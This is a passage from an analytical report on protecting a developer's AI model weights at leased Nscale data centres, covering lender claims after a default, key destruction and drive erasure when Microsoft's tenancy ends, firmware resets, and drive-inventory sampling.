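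Lenders to such projects usually have claims on more than the equipment. These can include the customer's payments, the bank account that receives them and the shares of the subsidiary that owns the site. After a default, the lenders could collect Microsoft's payments themselves, or take over the subsidiary and hire another company to run the site.

Lenders would have little reason to remove the chips while Microsoft was paying. Less than eight months of payments under the original Narvik agreement would equal the $790 million loan, before running costs. But if the chips and the building secured different loans, one group of lenders might want to sell the racks while the other wanted to keep the tenant.

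Lenders who took over a server would not gain a right to the tenant's data. The weights would belong to Microsoft or another developer, so Nscale could not pledge them. But whoever took control of the site could also take over its badges, door records and management controllers, which would give them much the same access as Nscale had. The new operator might be able to read the weights if Nscale or its staff could, but would find only encrypted files on the drives if the keys were elsewhere.

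The greater danger is probably disorder. Technicians might leave if they feared they would not be paid, and a buyer might want the machines before anyone had wiped them. Microsoft could reduce this danger by signing an agreement directly with the lenders. Such agreements commonly give a customer notice before the lenders act and let its service continue. Microsoft could also ask for time to erase its data before any machine leaves the site and for the right to reject a new operator.

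### Clearing the machines when Microsoft leaves

Even if Nscale stays solvent, Microsoft's tenancy will end some day.

After moving its work elsewhere, Microsoft should first remove Narvik's trays from the list of machines allowed to request encryption keys, and cancel the accounts and certificates used there. It could then destroy the key to the copies of each model stored at Narvik. This would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including one on a drive that a technician had secretly kept, unless a thief already had the key. But Narvik's copies must have a separate key. If Microsoft used the same key for a model everywhere, destroying it would also make the copies in its other data centres unreadable.

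Solid-state drives need more care because they can keep old data in spare areas that ordinary overwriting doesn't reach. Microsoft should use the drive's own secure erase command or delete the encryption key inside it, and have staff destroy any drive that does not respond.

Nscale would then have to reinstall the firmware on the main boards, management controllers, AI chips, network cards and switches. The network cards are easy to overlook. Many AI clusters use Nvidia's BlueField cards, each of which contains a small computer with its own operating system. Nanos and colleagues point out that wiping the server leaves that system untouched. They checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server on which a customer could reach the computer inside the card. The cause was a default setting that treats the server's administrator as trusted, and on bare metal the administrator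 is usually the customer.

A firmware reset at the end of a tenancy mostly protects the next customer from anything Microsoft or an intruder left behind. Microsoft would benefit more from a reset at the start of its tenancy, and whenever Nscale brings in a tray that another customer has used.

Someone also has to check that the drives are wiped and that none are missing. Suppose Nscale failed to wipe 1% of the 7,500 trays that would hold the Rubin chips. If Microsoft tested 300 trays at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a technician had hidden a single drive, the same sample would have only a 4% chance of including its tray. Finding a stolen drive therefore requires a full list of serial numbers, made when the machines arrive and updated after every repair.

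Monitoring records may reveal what Microsoft was running, which is a reason to delete them, but they may also be the only evidence of a theft discovered a year later. Microsoft could take a complete copy before asking Nscale to delete its own.

Loughton probably had no drives to wipe or weights to remove. *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reports that the site was still waiting for its grid connection in July 2026. Microsoft left in October, before its chips were due. Nscale may still have drawings or security requirements that Microsoft supplied for the site. Microsoft would want those back or destroyed, because they could show how it protects the places it still rents.
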